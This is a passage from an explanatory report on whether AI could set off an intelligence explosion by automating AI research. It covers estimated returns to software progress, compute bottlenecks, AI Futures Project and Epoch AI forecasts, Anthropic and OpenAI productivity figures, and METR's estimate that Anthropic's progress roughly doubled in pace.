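| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
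| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimate for language models is the most favourable to an explosion and concerns the most relevant technology. However, it describes a period when developers were adding chips quickly, which is one of the conditions Davidson and Houlden adjust for.

Tadepalli also objects to measuring AI researchers by a single quantity. If more copies can always make up for less ability, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks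 that still need people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks and adds no new researchers.

The share of tasks that AI can do is hard to observe, so Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete. If tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. On this measure, capability has a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while efficiency has a return of 1.07, as shown in the table. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations.

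This doesn't mean research taste is close to being automated. The method assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and METR's tasks have results that testers can score. A model that can do a week of programming may still be unable to choose a research direction, even if that takes a person only an afternoon.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That would be 900 times as much thinking, but they expect it to speed up software progress by a factor of only 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They based this estimate on a survey of five researchers, other forecasts and a simple economic model. They assume the company's stock of chips stays fixed from the start of the simulation.

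They measure an explosion in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and chips. They think an explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of progress into one year, and they put the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year at about 20%. They put the chance of three years of progress within four months at about 40%. Getting from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT took about three years.

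The three-year result depends less on *r* than one might expect, because an *r* below 1 rules out sustained acceleration but not a burst of fast progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to software, so an eightfold speedup in software progress, held for a year, would by itself produce four years of overall progress. Even with an *r* of 0.7, their formula gives about 15 doublings of software in the first year instead of the usual four. That is nearly two years of overall progress, before allowing for any further fall in *r*.

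Making ten years of progress in one year would require *r* to stay above 1 for much longer, so the ceiling would have to be far away. Davidson and Houlden think software could become between one million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before reaching the ceiling. They start from a rough estimate that a person learns with about one ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train the first fully automated researcher. They then add gains from things human brains cannot do, such as learning for thousands of years or copying knowledge directly between minds. They call the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty".

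They also tested the objections that earlier AI systems might use up the easiest improvements before full automation, and that retraining might delay each round. Neither changed the results much, because in the first case progress had already sped up before full automation, and in the second the company spent some of its efficiency gains on shorter training runs. They say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", but they trust the conclusion that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works.

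### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A stronger objection is that automated researchers would lack compute for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, perhaps by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better. If it is below 1, the supply of compute caps research effort, however many researchers are added.

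If the elasticity is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, an explosion could happen only if improvements got easier to find as software got better. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because it would mean that human researchers working at a constant rate could have started an explosion themselves.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate was 2.58, which implies that researchers can easily substitute for compute.

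Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. These experiments get more expensive as frontier models grow, and their cost has risen faster than wages. The companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

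Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both use the same 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company spent on research, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but if it were right, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer so much.

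Under Whitfill and Wu's formula, if researchers and experiments start out equally important, an unlimited number of researchers would double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5 and increase it 512-fold at 0.9. An explosion would hardly start if the elasticity were near zero. With an elasticity a little below 1, it would eventually stop, but perhaps not until AI was far beyond human level.

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, between the two estimates. They respond to the objection by arguing that growth in compute hasn't let companies run more frontier-sized experiments, because frontier models grew too, yet software still improved. They also think that improvements made after the main training run depend less on large experiments. Their reply is persuasive support for the claim that progress can continue with a fixed number of experiments, but weaker support for the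 claim that a hundred times as many researchers could speed up progress with that same number, because companies have never had so many researchers per experiment.

AI might also learn more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at predicting full-scale results from small experiments. If AI became steadily better at this, it could do more of its testing on small models, and the ceiling would rise.

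### From "AI 2027" to the latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project builds its model around that possibility. Its best-known work, "AI 2027", is an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). The scenario's supporting research forecast about eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another five to superintelligence in every field. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this means ten years of progress in 13 months, and their own model gives about a 20% chance of a faster explosion. By the summer of 2026, measurable progress had been about 75% as fast as in the scenario.

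The scenario's timeline was earlier than some of its authors' forecasts. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the project's model at the time gave December 2028. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced that model and put full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because the project now expected less help from AI before that point.

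The newer model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, until a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. In the second, AI acquires research taste, until it matches the best human researcher and can do the work without people. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or progress stalls for lack of chips. In this model, an AI is superintelligent if, at almost every mental task, it is twice as far ahead of the best person as that person is ahead of the median professional.

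Faster coding matters less at each later stage because the company runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest takeoffs in the simulations usually involve a "taste-only singularity". AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, so the same chips produce more progress, which improves its taste further. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, a condition much like *r* being above 1. The evidence on taste is the weak point, since few researchers have measured it in people or in AI. There must also be some limit to how much anyone can learn from one experiment.

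In December 2025 Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. The model with his settings gave 26% and 43%. He raised the three-year figure by more because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation has since moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explained a simpler way to estimate such a date. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that this gain doubled every five months. Full automation would come when programmers were about 20 times as fast as without AI, a gain of 19. Reaching that takes a little over four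 doublings, or 21 months, which again gives mid-2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date would be late 2027.

Two other methods, based on task lengths and AI companies' revenue, gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The authors also added the time needed to retrain models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

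*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's November estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. If half of progress comes from chips, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to produce that effect. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the project, had given less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November.

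All the authors now think an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Most of their methods point to 2027:

| Method | When AI makes human AI researchers unnecessary |
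|---|---|
| Full model, using only simulations that match the estimated speedup | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help with research, relative to general ability, continues | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does continues | Late 2027 |
| Growth in staff's own estimates of AI's help continues | Mid-2028 |

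This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself, and an error in either would affect more than one row. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The February date also comes from the small minority of simulations that matched the new figure, in a model that had just failed to predict it. The predicted date moved later when the simulations also had to match a slower speedup in May.

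Lifland and colleagues also report that a new toy model by Davidson predicts superintelligence in around a year. That result assumes a software-only singularity, so it estimates how fast an explosion might be if *r* is high enough, but is not evidence that *r* is that high.

### Epoch AI's model and its writers' doubts

Epoch AI's growth model, GATE, starts with an estimate, based on the human brain, of the computation needed to train an AI that can do everything people can. It divides research into many tasks and lets AI take them over as effective compute grows. The automated research improves software, which raises effective compute further. GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

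Davidson built a similar model in 2023 that first gave a date of 2040. Compute and algorithms had improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Much of the difference between such forecasts may therefore come from when the modellers last updated their data, rather than from disagreement about how self-improvement works.

GATE sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, so a few tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Whitfill and Wu estimated a different quantity, which concerns researchers and experiments, but the two have similar effects. An explosion can still happen in such a model if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

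According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than a tenfold gain in algorithms. That is about two years of software progress at the recent rate of roughly threefold a year. Davidson and Houlden expect the explosion to continue for at least several tenfold gains. Erdil's scepticism fits his chess estimate, the only central value of *r* in the table that is below 1.

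Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most improvement in software might come from better training data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few innovations that work best with very large amounts of compute. If so, part of the past progress used to estimate *r* came from adding chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat that progress, so the true *r* would be lower than estimated. But Epoch AI also thinks that some analyses of an intelligence explosion rest on overly conservative estimates, so it doesn't treat this as a reason to dismiss the idea.

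### The inputs that matter most

Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from the published ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on how wide each range is set. The rate of efficiency progress had the most influence on the outcome. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of runs in the fastest fifth produced one.

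In Tadepalli's model, the elasticity of substitution accounted for only 2% of the uncertainty, but the model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether an explosion is plausible depends largely on the elasticity. The elasticity also explains much of the disagreement between Forethought, which thinks having many researchers can partly make up for scarce experiments, and sceptics who think it can't.

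The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts depend most on how much AI is already speeding up research. Developers can measure this speedup again every few months, so estimates of it could soon become much less uncertain.

Efficiency progress should be measurable too. Tadepalli's main figure comes from the falling prices of open models over a short period, and published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. The companies that train the most capable models know how much compute each one took to train and takes to run, and they could narrow the range for *r* considerably by publishing those figures.

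## What Anthropic and OpenAI measure inside their own laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much code their models write, how long their AI agents run and how often the agents succeed. Outsiders have little other evidence on the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

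Most of the figures measure activity rather than improvements in models. Estimates of how much AI multiplied an Anthropic researcher's output in spring 2026 range from about 1.5 to 4 times, and the lower half of that range is easier to defend. Even a fourfold gain would probably not have doubled the pace of AI progress.

### Anthropic's code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude, and other software generates some of the rest, so people write less than a fifth. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

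A high share of AI-written code doesn't measure how much more people get done. Claude could reach 80% by replacing code that people used to write, or by adding four new lines, useful or not, for every line they still write. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

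Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere the same essay uses 2021–2025 as the baseline, which makes little difference because the amount of code merged had been flat until 2024 and most of the rise came in 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

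In one of Anthropic's own examples, from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic presents it as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the gain was the value of the fixes to the company, not four years of saved time.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

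Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research. Kwa treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI multiplies their code by eight but doesn't help with the rest. A standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, raises each input to the power of its original share of the time and multiplies the results:

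research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output is multiplied by 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.8. Each doubling of code raises output by only about 41%, because the researcher has no more ideas to test than before.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa tried other values and found that the answer barely changed:

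| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding. An eightfold rise in code then means that AI has made each hour of coding vastly more productive, and researchers also have many more hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day, and a smaller speedup per hour explains the same eightfold rise. These two effects almost cancel, so the implied overall speedup is similar in either case.

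The result is much more sensitive to the share of their time researchers used to spend coding. With the same formula, they would get twice as much done if coding had taken a third of their time, and four times as much if it had taken two-thirds. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, but admits being quite uncertain about it.

Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. If AI also helps less with important code than with routine code, research output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most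 of the increase, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025. Code per person was then 2.5 times the old level, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters.

Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. The model assumes that people divide their time in the way that most helps research, but they may also code because it has become more fun. Anthropic's count covers anyone who has merged code in the past year, so some of the gain may come from staff who don't do research.

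Another METR researcher, Nate Rush, thinks modest corrections are enough to undermine the conclusion. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give about 1.6 times as much research. But Kwa's calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

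Kwa's final figure of about 2.5 is reasonable, but Rush's objection is strong because neither correction is extreme and the two multiply. Anthropic could narrow the range by reporting how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code anyone uses.

### What staff say about their own output

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

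Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post written in the first person, objects that "four times" could mean several things:

- AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many staff.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
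- AI does some large share of the work, such as three-quarters of it.

A staff four times as large gets less done than the original staff working four times as fast, because a larger staff has to coordinate and can't always split a job. Last week's work is also a misleading basis for comparison, because people choose different tasks when they have AI.

The post's own estimate of the speed-up, in the sense of everyone working faster, is about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for engineering alone. Its author is not confident in these numbers, but thinks well-informed Anthropic staff would also put the figure nearer to 1.5 than to 4. If the fourfold figure were right in this sense, the author's median estimate of the time until full coding automation would fall from four years to about 1.3 years, mainly because AI would already be further along than the author had realised.

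A larger survey gives some idea of how self-reports go wrong. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and, separately, how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed but only 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the question's wording.

METR gives an example in which AI speeds up work far more than it raises the work's value. Someone spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the person can truthfully report a nearly fourfold speedup. But if the website hardly matters, the week's work was worth little more than an ordinary week's.

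METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents answered in terms of speed. The poll's wording about projects they would have worked on anyway should have ruled out cases like the website, but only if respondents took it into account. If they answered in terms of speed, and the gap between speed and value was the same as in METR's survey, the fourfold figure would correspond to a gain in value of about 1.9 to 2.7 times. The conversion is crude, but the range includes Kwa's estimate.

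Even the answers about value may be too high. In METR's earlier trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who knew that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and other respondents were recruited through its staff's contacts, so the survey is better evidence about how people misjudge AI's help than about how much AI helps at Anthropic.

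METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers rather than the people doing the work. OpenAI asked a more concrete question, which was how much of their team's headcount respondents would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer among 101 respondents was 40%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If the other 60% could do the whole team's work with agents, the agents would multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The respondents answered in autumn 2026, when they had better models than Anthropic's staff had in March.

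### Why uplift exceeds acceleration

Even if researchers get four times as much done, AI won't improve four times as fast, because research also needs compute for experiments. Redwood Research estimates the pace of AI research and development (R&D) as:

pace of R&D = researcher uplift^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, a fourfold uplift makes R&D about 2.1 times as fast. R&D accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect in this formula. Overall progress is therefore about 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times as fast.

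The same steps can be applied to the other estimates:

| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Pace of R&D | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| Kwa's basic formula | 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4× | 2.1× | 1.8× |

The exponents are judgements rather than measurements. Redwood Research considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for researchers. Across that range, a fourfold uplift would make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

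In April 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview, its published assessment of the model, that AI's help was "well short" of doubling the pace of progress. The first two rows of the table are consistent with this, but the fourfold uplift from the staff poll would nearly double the pace. Redwood Research disputes the system card's further claim that doubling would take about ten times the uplift Anthropic observed. If Anthropic meant the fourfold figure, doubling would take a 40-fold uplift, but the formula gives 5.3. A company that relied on the 40-fold figure could double its pace of progress long before it expected to.

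Kwa adds that compute is tripling every year. By the same formula, this would raise R&D effort about 1.6-fold a year with no help from AI. A company could therefore be speeding up considerably while reporting only a small contribution from AI.

The fourfold figure is more believable for later models. According to The Rundown AI, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models improved on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Redwood Research's formula gives an uplift of about 4.7 if AI explained all of the increase, and about 3.6 if it explained three-quarters.

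### Agent hours, spending and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one workday. The figure had been below one before June. The Rundown AI reports that it had reached 5.7 per researcher by October.

An agent-workday measures how long an agent runs, not a day's worth of human work. A researcher who leaves three agents running for eight hours adds three agent-workdays, whether they finish the job or make no progress. If a better model finished the same job in half the time, the count would fall.

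Spending has grown even faster. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. By October the median was $2,400. Udinmwen (2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the top users in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The medians imply the same growth rate that Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But OpenAI values the usage at the prices it charges customers, which the researchers don't pay, so the sums are weak evidence of what the work is worth. "Researcher" here also includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

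The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also rose, and in August it was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown significantly, which could have produced much of the increase without agents.

OpenAI's November report lists code changes and experiments as "outputs", alongside an index of model capability. In assessing whether AI progress is accelerating, however, code changes and experiments are inputs, and more capable models are the output. METR (2026) points out that measuring capability reveals gains only once a model has them. Counts of code changes and experiments are available earlier but are harder to interpret.

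How often researchers ask colleagues for help may be a more informative measure. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions so it could work on other improvements. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that the questions moved to. In this case, agents seem to have freed human time rather than just added activity.

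### How often agents succeed

OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line clarification or a rescue from a serious mistake, and how much time the agent saved depends heavily on which it was.

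The November figures measure how often agents succeeded without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable ones. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

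At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the user didn't need to make corrections. This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's, because the two companies sort tasks differently and use different judges.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also report how much of their AI R&D is done by AI. By this measure, Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take people, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If the Claude-led tasks took no human time and nothing else changed,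 the R&D as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast, according to Amdahl's law.

### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

Anthropic uses the same test to measure how well each new model carries out an experiment. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

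The test shows a large improvement at a task with a clear score. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already optimised Anthropic's real training code, so the test doesn't show that the company can train its models 52 times as fast. Gains also shrink when people and AI work together. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot trial with a similar task, people using a newer Claude model reached the same results about 1.8 times as fast as people using an older one.

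Anthropic tested models' research judgement using sessions from January to March 2026. The company picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, and showed models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, then compared each model's proposal with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time.

The 20% figure comes from 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well. Anthropic added these to check whether the judge was biased towards Claude, and the low rate suggests it wasn't. If both rates held across all of a researcher's decisions, the models would come out ahead overall only if the researcher chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time.

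At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that agents produce. This is limited evidence of poor judgement, because deciding what to research may take one paragraph while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. Staff interviews provide more direct evidence. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the main stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

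## Outside audits and controlled experiments

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Yet when outside researchers gave AI agents open-ended research questions that year, the agents did all the engineering but made little progress. The findings are compatible because people in AI companies still choose what to research and judge the results, while AI does much of the work in between. This can speed up progress considerably, but the gains are limited unless AI's judgement improves.

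### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw a forecast of a future model's performance, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

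METR relies on donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could disclose that information had been redacted and say whether a finding depended heavily on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

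That is a plausible reason, since rivals would want to know exactly what had made Anthropic faster. But it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important evidence. Publishing that evidence might not have settled the matter either, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

### How METR got a factor of 1.9

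METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Such an index can keep rising as harder benchmarks replace easier ones, so it can remain informative after models answer nearly everything on a single benchmark correctly. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how quickly they have risen since.

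| Comparison | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9× |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5–2.8× |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9× |
| With models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The confidence interval covers statistical noise but not the possibility that METR chose the wrong method. The range across methods is more worrying because it extends down to 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration.

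METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration only corrects that error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The two explanations have opposite implications for how far to trust the 1.9, and the public data don't show which is right.

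Another difficulty is that Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new and larger family of models, during the period. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out this reading. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the discussion forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits quite well if progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before.

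A company can make a one-time jump by training a much larger model, but sustained acceleration needs a continuing cause. dprkay finds a smaller acceleration than METR does, but still a substantial one. The evidence is therefore stronger for some acceleration than for any exact figure.

### Why METR credits AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI's help, such as more chips, more staff or a good idea someone happened to have in 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and that AI's help accounts for most of the acceleration now.

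This order of events fits Anthropic's own figures, which show that Claude still led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026. AI that led so little of the work then is unlikely to have caused a large acceleration the previous autumn, though whatever did cause it may still be contributing.

Ruling out compute eliminates one possible cause but does not show that AI was responsible. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) found no decisive evidence of the cause in the public report. The 80% figure is therefore an informed guess. Mowshowitz points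 out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which counts somewhat in its favour because the team was not simply confirming what it already believed.

METR also saw no obvious bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. The finding matters because sceptics who expect a software intelligence explosion to stall mainly cite a shortage of compute for experiments. But a company might not notice a bottleneck until it reached it, as happened at Anthropic with code review.

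### What a doubling requires of researchers

Redwood Research's formula implies that AI must multiply researchers' output by about 5.3 to double the pace of progress. Cotra reaches a higher figure by similar reasoning. If algorithms used to account for half of progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

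If researchers and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researcher uplift. Making progress two to three times as fast would therefore require a researcher uplift of four to nine times.

Cotra then accounts for faster progress using up easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to maintain the new speed. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be about ten after several months. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve, but this is weak support because people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

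Future progress depends partly on whether AI keeps becoming more useful to researchers. If its usefulness stopped growing, progress would gradually slow again. If it grows quickly enough, each gain could help produce a larger one, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. A single year of progress at about twice the old pace is compatible with either outcome.

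### Time horizons

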